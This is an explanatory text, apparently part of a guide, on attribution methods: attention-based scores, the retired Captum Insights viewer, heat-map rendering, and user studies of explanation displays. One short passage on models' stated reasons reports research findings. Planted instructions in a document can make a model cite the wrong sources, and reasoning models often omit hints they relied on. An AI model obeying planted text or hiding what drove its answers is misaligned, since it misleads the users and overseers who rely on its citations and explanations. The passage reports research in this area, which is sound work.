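Attention weights are unreliable as relevance scores, although they are positive, add up to 1 and need no extra computation. A weight shows only how strongly a layer draws on a position, and the result also depends on the value the layer reads there. If a layer gives token A a weight of 0.9 and token B a weight of 0.1, and the values are 0 and 5, the result is 0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · 5 = 0.5, all of it from B. In later layers, a token's position also holds information from other tokens.

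The evidence from experiments is mixed. In the ContextCite tests, average attention weights did almost as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B and badly for Phi-3-mini. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, trace the problem to averaging. A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and only some of them reflect where the model gets its information. Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient for each head by predicting the effects of random deletions:

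score of source s = Σh θh · (attention of head h to s)

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 model runs, from 32 deletions for each of 2,000 examples. After that, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of a single run. AT2 was about as faithful as a linear fit that uses many deletions for each response, even on a model where plain averages failed. Attention weights can therefore predict the effect of deletions, but finding out which heads are reliable requires running deletions first.

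### A model's stated reasons

When a model explains its own answer, the explanation is also generated text, and the model may have produced it in a different way from the answer. Wei and colleagues found that models' own rankings of their reasoning steps were much less faithful than scores from deletion. The published version of *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2025) also found that, for summaries and answers to questions, scores from altered inputs were more faithful than self-explanations. Wang and colleagues showed that instructions planted in a document can make a model cite the wrong texts.

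A model generates its answer partly from its written reasoning, so a reasoning step can influence the answer, and deleting the step tests whether it did. But even when a step influenced the answer, the reasoning may leave out something else that did. Researchers test for such omissions by adding a hint to the prompt and checking whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which reasoning models mentioned the hint they used in only 1% to 20% of cases, and a 2026 evaluation of 12 open models in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Attribution can help detect these omissions. If deleting the hint makes the answer much less probable, the answer depended on the hint, even if the reasoning never mentions it.

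## How Captum Insights presented attributions

Attribution methods produce numerical scores, which engineers mostly view as pictures. Making these pictures involves choosing which examples to show, which class to explain, how to combine the scores of a pixel's colour channels, and how dark to draw each score. Captum Insights made most of these choices for the user. Its source code is public, so anyone can check what it did with the scores.

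### The library and its viewer

Facebook released Captum in 2019. In *Captum*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) explain that existing collections of attribution methods, such as DeepExplain and InterpretML, had too little support for PyTorch, and that tools built for images were hard to adapt to other data. They wanted a library that would work with any PyTorch model, including those that take images, text, audio or video as input. All methods in Captum follow the same code pattern, so it is easy to switch between them.

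Captum has three groups of methods. *Primary attribution* scores the features of the input, *layer attribution* scores the units of a hidden layer, and *neuron attribution* scores the input features by their contribution to a single hidden unit.

Captum's project page on PyPI, the Python package index, demonstrates all three on the small network from the earlier discussion of zero scores. At the input (0.69, 0.07, 0.87), integrated gradients gave x1 a score of 0 because its effects through two hidden units cancelled out. Layer attribution gives the three hidden units scores of 0, −0.35 and −4.96, so most of the drop in the output comes through the last unit. Neuron conductance counts only the part of each feature's effect that passes through a chosen unit. For the middle unit, it gives x1 a score of 1.34 and x3 a score of −1.68. The primary attribution alone would not show that x1 had any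 effect on the middle unit.

In the same example, the layer scores should add up to −5.42, as the feature scores do, but they add up to −5.31. Captum reports the difference of 0.11 as the convergence delta. Both non-zero layer scores are about 2% too small.

Facebook AI's launch announcement, *Open-sourcing Captum*, introduced an early release of Captum Insights that supported only integrated gradients. Later versions had a menu of methods. Engineers could open Captum Insights in a web browser or in a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines code with its results. Captum's documentation gave a single command that started the viewer with a sample model for CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

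### What the engineer supplied

According to the reference page, Captum's *Insights*, an engineer had to supply the following:

- one or more trained models
- the names of the classes
- a description of each input, with functions that prepare it for the model, construct its baseline and convert it into a form that people can read
- batches of examples with their correct labels
- if needed, a function that converts the model's output into class scores, such as softmax.

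The viewer's code uses the word "feature" for a whole input, such as a photograph or a question. The word usually means a part of an input with its own score, so a single photograph has many features.

Captum provided ready-made descriptions for images, text and tables of numbers. Text needed the most preparation because a language network works with lists of numbers. The engineer had to supply one function that turned word codes into these lists and another that turned the codes back into words for display. A batch could also contain information that the model needed but which should not receive scores, such as the length of a question.

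### How the viewer selected examples

The source code that Captum published on its website shows how the viewer filled the screen:

1. It took the next batch from the dataset and went through the examples one at a time.
2. It ran the model and ranked the classes by score.
3. It skipped examples that did not match the user's filters.
4. It computed an attribution for the top class, using integrated gradients unless the user had chosen another method.
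5. It continued with further batches until it had at least four examples.

Users could filter examples by class and by whether the prediction was correct. The class filter matched the model's top class, not the correct label. An engineer who selected "elephant" and "incorrect" would therefore see other animals that the model had mistaken for elephants, but not elephants that it had mistaken for something else. To find those, the engineer would have to filter by each wrong class in turn or load a dataset that contained only elephants.

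The viewer counted matching examples only after finishing each batch, so a batch of 16 could put 16 examples on the screen. It kept up to four recent batches and repeated them when the dataset ran out. The search stopped only when it had found enough examples, so it would have continued forever if none matched the filters.

Four examples are often too few to reveal a fault. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the Clever Hans study had a source tag, so the chance that four randomly chosen horse pictures would all lack it is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The viewer also took examples in dataset order, so they were random only if the engineer had shuffled the data.

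When the user selected another class for an example on the screen, the viewer recomputed the attribution from a stored copy of that example, so the user could ask why the model had preferred "elephant" to "man". Comparing attribution methods was more awkward, because fetching results with a new method cleared the screen and loaded the next batch of examples. An engineer could keep the same examples by putting them all in a single batch, which the viewer then showed again each time.

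When it compared several models, the viewer showed attributions for the same class in all of them, normally the top class of the first model. This made the heat maps comparable, but the second model's map could be for a class that model had ranked low.

### Three questions about an elephant

Captum's tutorial for the viewer uses a network that answers questions about pictures. An image network processes the picture, and another part processes the question. A final layer combines their outputs and scores every answer in a fixed list, so the whole network is a classifier with each answer as a class.

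The tutorial loads one photograph of an elephant and asks three questions about it:

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| what is on the picture | elephant |
| what color is the elephant | gray |
| where is the elephant | zoo |

Since the viewer wanted four examples and the dataset had three, the first question came up a second time.

The baseline for the picture is a grid of zeros, which the tutorial describes as a black image. The baseline for the question is a row of padding tokens, the placeholders used to fill up short sentences, with one token for each word. Integrated gradients then gradually changes both inputs together from their baselines to the real picture and question. Because words can't be changed gradually, the method changes the lists of numbers that represent them.

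A grid of zeros is black only if the software normalizes it, as the tutorial does with the picture before it enters the network. Normalizing means subtracting an average brightness and dividing by a standard deviation. If these are 0.5 and 0.25, a black pixel becomes (0 − 0.5)/0.25 = −2, and a normalized value of 0 represents medium grey. An engineer should check whether the software normalizes the zeros, because integrated gradients did much worse in *CLEVR-XAI* with a black baseline than with the average colour.

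Kokhlikyan and colleagues include a screenshot of the result for the first question. The network assigned "elephant" a probability of 0.551, followed by "man" with 0.007 and "people" with 0.005. The remaining 0.437 went to other answers. Captum Insights displayed the photograph beside a heat map titled "Attribution Magnitude", with the words of the question below. It also showed one figure for the overall contribution of the photograph and one for that of the question.

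The heat map probably explained a logit rather than the probability shown on the screen. The tutorial applies softmax to obtain the probabilities, but the viewer passed the attribution method the model itself, which returns logits. If so, the map could reflect changes that affect all the logits equally and so leave the probabilities the same.

### One figure per input

Kokhlikyan and colleagues intended the contribution figures to show whether the picture or the question provided stronger evidence. They describe the figures as "aggregated attribution magnitudes", which suggests a sum of absolute values. But the name of the function that computes them is short for "calculate net contribution", which suggests a sum in which positive and negative scores cancel out.

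The difference can be large. Suppose the picture's pixels have positive scores that total 6 and negative scores that total −5, while the question's words have only positive scores, which total 2.

| Input | Positive scores | Negative scores | Net sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 6 | −5 | 1 | 11 |
| Question | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

By net sums, the picture accounts for 33% of the total and the question for 67%. By sums of absolute values, the shares are 85% and 15%. If the picture's positive and negative scores cancelled exactly, at 6 and −6, its net share would be 0%, even though the network might be relying on it heavily.

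The net sum has a clear meaning because, by completeness, the picture as a whole accounts for 1 of the 3 units by which the output exceeds its baseline value. The sum of absolute values has no such meaning, and it favours inputs with many parts. The tutorial's picture consists of 602,112 numbers (448 by 448 pixels with three colour channels), while the first question has five words. If noise gave each of the picture's numbers a score of 0.00001 or −0.00001, their absolute values would add up to about 6, about three times the question's total in the example. In a net sum, most of this noise would cancel out.

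The viewer's code labels the contribution as a percentage. Dividing by a total removes the scale, so net sums of 0.01 and 0.02 for two inputs give the same percentages as 1 and 2. A user could not tell from the percentages whether the inputs had changed the output a lot or hardly at all.

A more direct way to find out whether the network needs the picture is to replace the whole picture with its baseline and run the network again. Doing the same for the question, and then for both together, takes four runs, including the original. If the network needs both inputs, as the alarm needs both sensors, removing either would remove the answer, which no division into percentages can show.

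The same kind of total is useful for other mixed inputs. In a workshop version of the paper, *Captum* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues describe a model that predicts ad clicks from 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. They combined the integrated gradients for 1,100 ads to see which kind of feature gave the stronger signal. A total over so many examples depends less on the peculiarities of any one, but positive and negative scores from different examples can cancel out.

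### From scores to colours

Captum's image functions, which are still part of the library, turn scores into a heat map in five steps:

1. Add up the scores of each pixel's colour channels.
2. Take the absolute value of each sum. (Users can instead ask for positive scores only, negative scores only, or both with their signs.)
3. Sort the values from smallest to largest and add them up until the sum reaches 98% of the total. The last value added is the threshold t.
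4. Divide every value by t, and replace results above 1 with 1.
5. Colour the pixels from white for 0 to dark blue for 1.

With the default settings, the shade of a pixel with the summed score s is therefore

shade = min(|s| / t, 1)

For example, a four-pixel image might have scores of 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The absolute values total 1. Added from smallest to largest, they reach 0.98 only with the last pixel, so t is 0.4. The table compares this attribution with one whose scores are a thousand times smaller.

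| Scores | Threshold | Shades |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, −0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |
| 0.0001, −0.0002, 0.0003, 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |

The two heat maps are identical, although the four pixels together raised the output by 0.6 in the first case and by 0.0006 in the second. Captum prints a warning only when the threshold is below 0.00001, and even then it draws the map at full strength. This was a deliberate change, as older release notes reproduced by Safety CLI list a fix that made the image functions rescale even when the threshold is close to zero.

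Readers therefore cannot compare dark areas in two separate maps. The colour bar, which is off by default, does not help because it runs from 0 to 1 in the rescaled units. Joining the two grids of scores into one array before drawing them can solve this by giving both the same threshold.

The second pixel in the example lowered the output, but it has the same shade as a pixel that raised the output by the same amount. So a dark patch in a map for "elephant" may be evidence against an elephant. The setting that keeps the signs draws positive scores in green and negative ones in red. It is better for most questions about a single prediction, although the map is harder to read when positive and negative pixels are finely mixed.

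Adding up the channels' scores can also remove information. If a pixel scores 0.5 for red and −0.5 for blue, it stays white, although the network responds to both channels. Simonyan and colleagues avoided this in their saliency maps by using the largest absolute value among the channels.

The threshold in the third step is meant to keep a few extreme pixels from making the rest of the map too pale. The 2% refers to the total of the scores, not the number of pixels, so a single pixel can still make the rest pale if it has more than 2% of the total. Suppose 999 pixels score 0.1 each and one pixel scores 1. That pixel has about 1% of the total, so the sum reaches 98% before it, and t is 0.1. All 1,000 pixels are dark blue, and the map doesn't show that one score is ten times the others. If the one pixel scores 10 instead, it has 9% of the total. The sum can't reach 98% without it, so t is 10,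 and the other 999 pixels have a shade of 0.01. The map looks blank except for a single dot.

Users can also lay the heat map over a grey copy of the photograph, or multiply the photograph by the heat map's values so that low-scoring parts turn black. The second style cannot show whether a score is positive or negative, because it only changes how bright each pixel is.

The title "Attribution Magnitude" indicates that Captum Insights also used absolute values for pictures. Users could change four settings in the viewer: the attribution method, its options, the classes and the filter for correct predictions. None of these controlled signs, clipping or colours, so an engineer who wanted to see which pixels counted against "elephant" had to draw the map outside the viewer, using the image functions.

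Captum's text display keeps the signs of the scores. Kokhlikyan and colleagues show a table of six short film reviews with the words coloured by integrated gradients, and explain that green words support the predicted class and red words count against it. But the table lists "pos", for positive, as the explained class in every row, including three reviews that the model classified as negative. If the table is right, a red word in "It was a horrible movie" counts against the positive class and so supports the model's negative prediction. Readers therefore need to know which class the scores explain before they can interpret the colours.

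### What was missing from the screen

The viewer did not show the convergence delta. For each example, it stored the attributions, the correct label, the predictions, the explained class and the model's number, but no error value. An engineer who had chosen too few points for integrated gradients would have seen a map and percentages that looked normal. To check the error, the engineer would have had to run the attribution again in code, using Captum itself.

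Each input could have only one baseline, although the baseline setting accepted a list. Engineers chose the baseline before opening the viewer and could not change it on the screen, so they had to set up two viewers to compare a black baseline with a white one. This is a serious restriction for integrated gradients, because changing the baseline can change the sign of a score.

Captum Insights also needed labelled examples. The code accepted batches without labels but skipped every example in them, so if the whole dataset was unlabelled, the search for four examples never ended. Attribution does not require the correct answer, so the labels were used only for display and to filter for correct predictions. An engineer could assign an arbitrary class to each new example, but this made the filter meaningless.

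Captum has two measures for testing attributions, infidelity and maximum sensitivity, but Captum Insights displayed neither. Kokhlikyan and colleagues list both for the six film reviews. Lower infidelity is better, and it was 0.00 for all six, but this may mean little because their test used very small random changes to the input, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Infidelity is an average of squared errors, so if these changes moved the model's output by less than 0.07, even scores of zero for every word would have had an infidelity below 0.005, which rounds to 0.00.

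Maximum sensitivity was between 0.02 and 0.05, meaning that small changes to the input altered the scores by at most 2% to 5%. Captum divides the change in the attribution by the size of the original attribution, which makes results for different models easier to compare.

### Run times in 2020 and 2021

An interactive viewer has to compute attributions while the user waits. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured how long Captum took to attribute a prediction for one image on up to eight graphics processors (GPUs) with 16 GB of memory each. The first two columns give times for VGG19, an image classifier, on a 224 by 224 pixel image. The third, from the 2021 version, gives times for a network that divides a larger image into segments.

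| GPUs | Integrated gradients, classifier | Feature ablation, classifier | Integrated gradients, segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.62 s | 140.4 s | 90.49 s |
| 4 | 26.41 s | 38.39 s | 32.14 s |
| 8 | 15.06 s | 22.02 s | 21.45 s |

Ablation ran 6.4 times as fast on eight GPUs as on one, but integrated gradients on the classifier ran only 2.8 times as fast. The classifier's times for integrated gradients look long because the test used 2,990 points on the path, about 60 times Captum's default of 50. At the same rate, 50 points would have taken about 0.7 seconds on one GPU, which is fast enough for a viewer like Captum Insights.

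To fit such calculations into memory, Captum splits the points of a path into smaller groups, processes the groups one at a time and combines the results, so time rather than memory limits the number of points. For ablation with small inputs, it instead puts several altered copies into one batch so that the model can process them together.

### Retirement, and what remains

The developers announced the end of Captum Insights in the release notes for version 0.8.0. The notes, as Ecosyste.ms reproduces them, list the plan among changes to requirements and give no reason. The developers removed the code from the library in February 2026. The project page for version 0.9.0 describes the viewer as "retired after v0.8.0" and unsupported, and refers readers to the 0.8.0 version of the repository for the old code. Programs that import the viewer no longer work with current versions of Captum.

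Captum still includes the attribution methods, their layer and neuron versions, the two measures and the image functions. It has also grown since the viewer first appeared. In version 0.4, Meta AI (2021) added layer-wise relevance propagation, developed with the Technical University of Berlin. Later versions added classes for language models and methods that estimate how much individual training examples influenced a prediction.

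An engineer who wants a similar display today has to write the code that selects and lays out the examples, but can then filter by the correct label, keep the signs of the attributions, average over several baselines and print the convergence delta next to each map. Since version 0.7.0, Captum can also compute attributions for a whole dataset, so the display doesn't have to stop at four examples. The current image functions can return a finished heat map as an array of numbers, which is easier to include in another program. By default, they still take absolute values and rescale each map separately.

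## What engineers understand from attribution displays

A display of attribution scores may help a reader predict what the model will do with a new input, find a fault in the model or its data, or decide when to trust a prediction. Researchers can test each of these abilities with a task that has a correct answer.

Many studies measure only what people think of an attribution display. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), for example, asked 37 practitioners to rate how relevant and clear some attributions were. Such ratings cannot show whether the attributions helped anyone do their work. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites research in which users were as satisfied with placebo explanations as with ones they could act on. Sarpong and Commey point out that tests with experts on real tasks remain rare.

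### Reading the plots

A display can help people only if they read it correctly. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Each participant saw plots of a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. About half saw SHAP plots for boosted decision trees, and the rest saw plots for a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate function for each feature. Everyone had access to a tutorial.

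Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe the score axis in plots of single predictions. Another 16.4% gave a partial description, and 23.4% showed only a superficial understanding, for instance by repeating the axis title. The remaining 54.6% did not understand it. Many participants mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the correct labels.

Kaur and colleagues swapped the feature names for about half the participants, so that the least important features appeared as the most important. These participants thought the model less reasonable than the others did, but they found the explanations just as reasonable and the model just as ready for deployment. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model ready. People with more machine-learning experience read the plots more accurately and gave lower ratings.

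The layout of a plot also matters. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) tested 818 people, most of them non-experts, on a model that recommended loans to men more often than to women. In the main comparison, each group saw the same seven loan scenarios in one of six displays. The researchers standardized the scores and the order of the features, so the differences came mainly from the design. Participants had to say whether the model would approve the loan, which feature mattered most and which features pushed towards each answer.

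| Display | Comprehension | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 table | 36.3 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 58.3 |
| Anchors rules | 23.0 | 53.9 |

The four displays that stated each feature's effect did much better than the two that left readers to infer it. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the ceteris-paribus profiles, because the test was mostly about contributions. These profiles plot how the output changes as one feature changes and the others stay fixed, which scores don't show.

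People who understood the model better tended to trust it less (correlation −0.28), largely because they noticed the bias, and they were right to trust it less. In a follow-up experiment, a design that made the bias less noticeable raised trust, although the model was just as biased. A display that raises trust is therefore not necessarily better.

Participants' sense of how well they had understood correlated only weakly with their actual comprehension, at 0.33, and accounted for about a tenth of the variation. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, confidence and accuracy correlated more strongly, at 0.49, but a correlation of that size still leaves many people confident in wrong answers.

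### Predicting the model

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether heat maps teach people to predict a model's answers, using 1,150 participants recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some had heat maps while studying, but nobody had them during the test. The table gives the share of correct predictions in the last round for three of the six methods.

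| Images | No heat map | Saliency map | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9% | 73.3% | 78.0% | 84.1% |
| Leaves of two plant families | 78.6% | 82.4% | 86.3% | 82.4% |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 58.8% | 58.2% | 61.4% | 54.1% |

Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad clearly helped with the huskies and wolves. Saliency maps, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped with the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes. A group shown maps that did not depend on the model gained little or nothing, so the benefit did not come merely from having a map to look at.

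The husky model had learned to use the background, such as snow or grass. Once a map highlights the snow, a person can state the rule and apply it to the next picture. With two kinds of fox, a map might highlight the ears without showing whether their width, length or colour matters. Colin and colleagues describe this as knowing where to look but not what to look for. They found that the maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Their explanation fits the three tasks well, though three is a small number.

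Scores on the deletion test, which measures faithfulness, did not predict which methods helped people, and some of the most useful methods did poorly on it. A faithful map can therefore still be useless to its reader. Faithfulness still matters, because a map that is easy to understand but unfaithful to the model would mislead.

### Finding a fault

Kaur and colleagues also watched 11 data scientists explore the census data and a model with one of the two tools. They had planted several problems. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, so that the predictions jumped at 38. Four of the 11 were suspicious. One could not say why 38 had such a strong effect, but accepted it because the plot clearly showed it. Only one noticed that the data listed federal employees under three different names.

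On average, participants noticed fewer than half of the six issues, even though Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. (Nobody worked without a tool, so the study cannot show whether the tools helped at all.)

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells models for recognizing dog breeds. Participants saw pictures, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. They firmly rejected models with wrongly labelled training data or a randomized top layer, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and they hardly used the maps.

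One model relied on the background of the pictures. Engineers most need heat maps for this kind of fault, because the predictions can look fine. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected. Even so, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for the three attribution methods, and some people still recommended the model. They had seen the evidence but were not sure what it implied. In the husky experiment, by contrast, people had to make predictions from what they saw, which may have forced them to work out the rule.

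Attributions sometimes lead researchers to real faults. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) concerns models that predict whether a student will answer the next exercise correctly. In one dataset, exercises that involved several skills appeared in more than one row, so the answer leaked into a feature for the student's recent accuracy. That feature had the highest average score of the 13 features, 1.384. After the researchers rebuilt the dataset, its score fell to 0.213 and its rank to fifth.

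A high score for recent accuracy looks reasonable, so a bar chart alone probably would not have made anyone suspicious. The researchers found the fault by removing features and checking the effect, and withdrew an earlier conclusion about which features mattered in different datasets.

### Deciding when to trust a prediction

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 experiments with 50 people each. In one, participants saw photographs of birds with Grad-CAM maps and judged whether the model was right. The researchers hid the species names so participants had to rely on the maps. Participants believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

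Such a judgement contains almost no information. If a model is right 80% of the time and a participant believes a prediction, the chance that it is right rises only to about 81%:

0.8 · 0.724 / (0.8 · 0.724 + 0.2 · 0.672) ≈ 0.81

In another experiment, participants saw maps for four possible species and had to pick the correct species. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Participants across the experiments still wanted a model without explanations to be 6% to 11% more accurate before they would choose it over one with explanations.

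The bird experiments had no comparison group without maps, so they do not show that the maps caused the misplaced trust. Other research does point to such an effect. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,500 people, who were more likely to accept a model's recommendation, even a wrong one, if it came with an explanation.

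*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. Participants judged cases such as loan applications and financial transactions, either without an explanation or with one of eight versions of Shapley values. The interface was always the same, and the versions differed only in how they represented absent features.

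No version reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. For the version with the best result, the data are consistent with anything from somewhat worse decisions to clearly better ones. Three of the versions had a clearer effect on confidence, making the odds of a higher rating about one and a half times as high as without an explanation. The version with a baseline of zero did best on the deletion test, but participants found it the most confusing.

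Saliency maps may not contain the information needed to spot errors. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measured how strongly each map concentrated on the relevant part of the chest, for 303,768 decisions by each of two models. Adding this measure to an error detector based on the model's own confidence never raised the detector's AUROC (0.5 for guessing) by more than 0.011. For one model, the maps of correct and incorrect decisions differed in opposite ways at different hospitals, so a rule learned at the first hospital made the detector worse elsewhere. A radiologist might see more in a map than this one measure captures, but the model's confidence is the better starting point for finding errors.

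Heat maps can also improve decisions. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), workers from an electronics factory made 9,600 judgements about whether products were defective. Workers who saw heat maps with the AI's advice had a median error rate one fifth that of workers who got the same kind of advice without them. Heat maps also improved medical experts' performance in a second experiment.

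Maps helped with the factory task but not with the birds or the fraud cases, probably because a factory worker can check the model's answer by looking at the highlighted spot for a defect. The map also saves the worker from having to search. When a bar attributes a fraud warning to the size of a payment, the analyst can't check the warning in the same way, because a large payment can be legitimate.

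### What interactive tools let the reader do

A model's answer is easier to check if the reader can change the input and run the model again, which SHAP's plots do not allow. A *waterfall plot* starts at the output for the baseline and adds one bar per feature until it reaches the prediction. A *force plot* puts the same bars on a single line, with positive and negative ones pushing from opposite sides. In a study by Kaur and colleagues, one data scientist asked whether a force plot required calipers.

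Readers can also misread the steps of a waterfall plot. For the alarm at (1, 3) with the baseline (2, 0), the Shapley values are −½ and 1½, so a plot with the smaller bar first goes from 0 to −½ and then to 1. A reader might think that −½ is the output after changing only the first reading, but that output is min(1, 0) = 0, and the alarm never produces a negative output from real readings.

Google's Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) shows scores next to a running model. Users can edit a sentence, rerun the model and compare the results. Inseq, a toolkit for text generation, draws a table with one row per input token and one column per generated token, so users can see which parts of a prompt affected each generated word. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) turns Inseq's scores into an interactive heat map and has a language model explain it in writing.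 The explanation can add errors, so the developers also check it for faithfulness.

| Display | Form of the scores | What the reader can do beyond looking |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP waterfall plot | Bars with numbers | Change the input in code and redraw |
| SHAP force plot | Bars on one line | Change the input in code and redraw |
| LIT | Coloured words beside the prediction | Edit the input, rerun and compare |
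| Inseq | Table of input and output tokens | Change the prompt in code and rerun |
| Captum Insights (retired) | Heat maps and coloured words | Choose another class or method |

ELIA shows that researchers were still building on Inseq in 2026, and raitap's *Visualisers* draws SHAP's waterfall and force plots alongside Captum's heat maps. Other projects may use a tool that its developers no longer update, so an engineer should check its latest release before depending on it.

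Practitioners want to interact with their tools. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes ten practitioners who tried an explanation tool on a practical task. Most answered questions with it successfully, and they often used all the available views and asked to switch between them. They also needed a good tutorial, although the survey by Kaur and colleagues suggests that a tutorial alone isn't enough.

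### What a display should show

Many readers mistake scores for predictions, so a display should name the target in words and show its value and unit next to the scores. It should also show the baseline, because in the fraud study, changing how the explanation represented absence was enough to change people's confidence without improving their decisions.

The comparison of layouts supports printing each score as a number with its sign. Image maps have too many scores for that, so they need a labelled colour bar, and maps that readers will compare need a shared scale. None of these studies tested whether readers benefit from seeing the approximation error, but without it readers cannot know whether the scores add up to the correct total. raitap can draw this error, called the convergence delta, as a bar for each example so that large errors stand out.

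A second method is most useful if it measures something different from the first. For the alarm at (1, 3), the second sensor scores 0 with integrated gradients, which suggests that it does not matter, but 1 with ablation. If the display explains what each method measures, readers have less reason to pick whichever score they like better.

An attribution display should let the reader test whether the high-scoring features caused the prediction. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), masking the highest-scoring prompt tokens, about two on average, was enough to stop a language model from producing a wrong token. A careful test would also mask the same number of low-scoring tokens, because masking any part of a prompt may change the answer.

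For the alarm, all this fits into a small table:

| Item | Display at (1, 3) |
|---|---|
| Target | Alarm output: 1 |
| Baseline | Both sensors at 0, output 0 |
| Integrated gradients | First sensor +1, second sensor 0 |
| Approximation error | 0 |
| Ablation | First sensor +1, second sensor +1 |
| Test: raise the first reading to 2 | Output rises to 2 |
| Test: raise the second reading to 4 | Output stays at 1 |

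Unnecessary material in an explanation can do harm. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested this with 83 people, some of whom saw extras such as histograms and profiles of similar candidates alongside a biased model's explanations. Kaufman and colleagues likewise found that people noticed bias more readily in simpler displays.

A team can test its own display before relying on it. Half the participants can study a set of predictions with the display and half without it, and then everyone predicts the model's answers for new inputs. Coworkers who have not worked on the model are better participants than people recruited online, because engineers may read plots differently. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50, and Kim and colleagues spent $70 on an experiment with 50 people.
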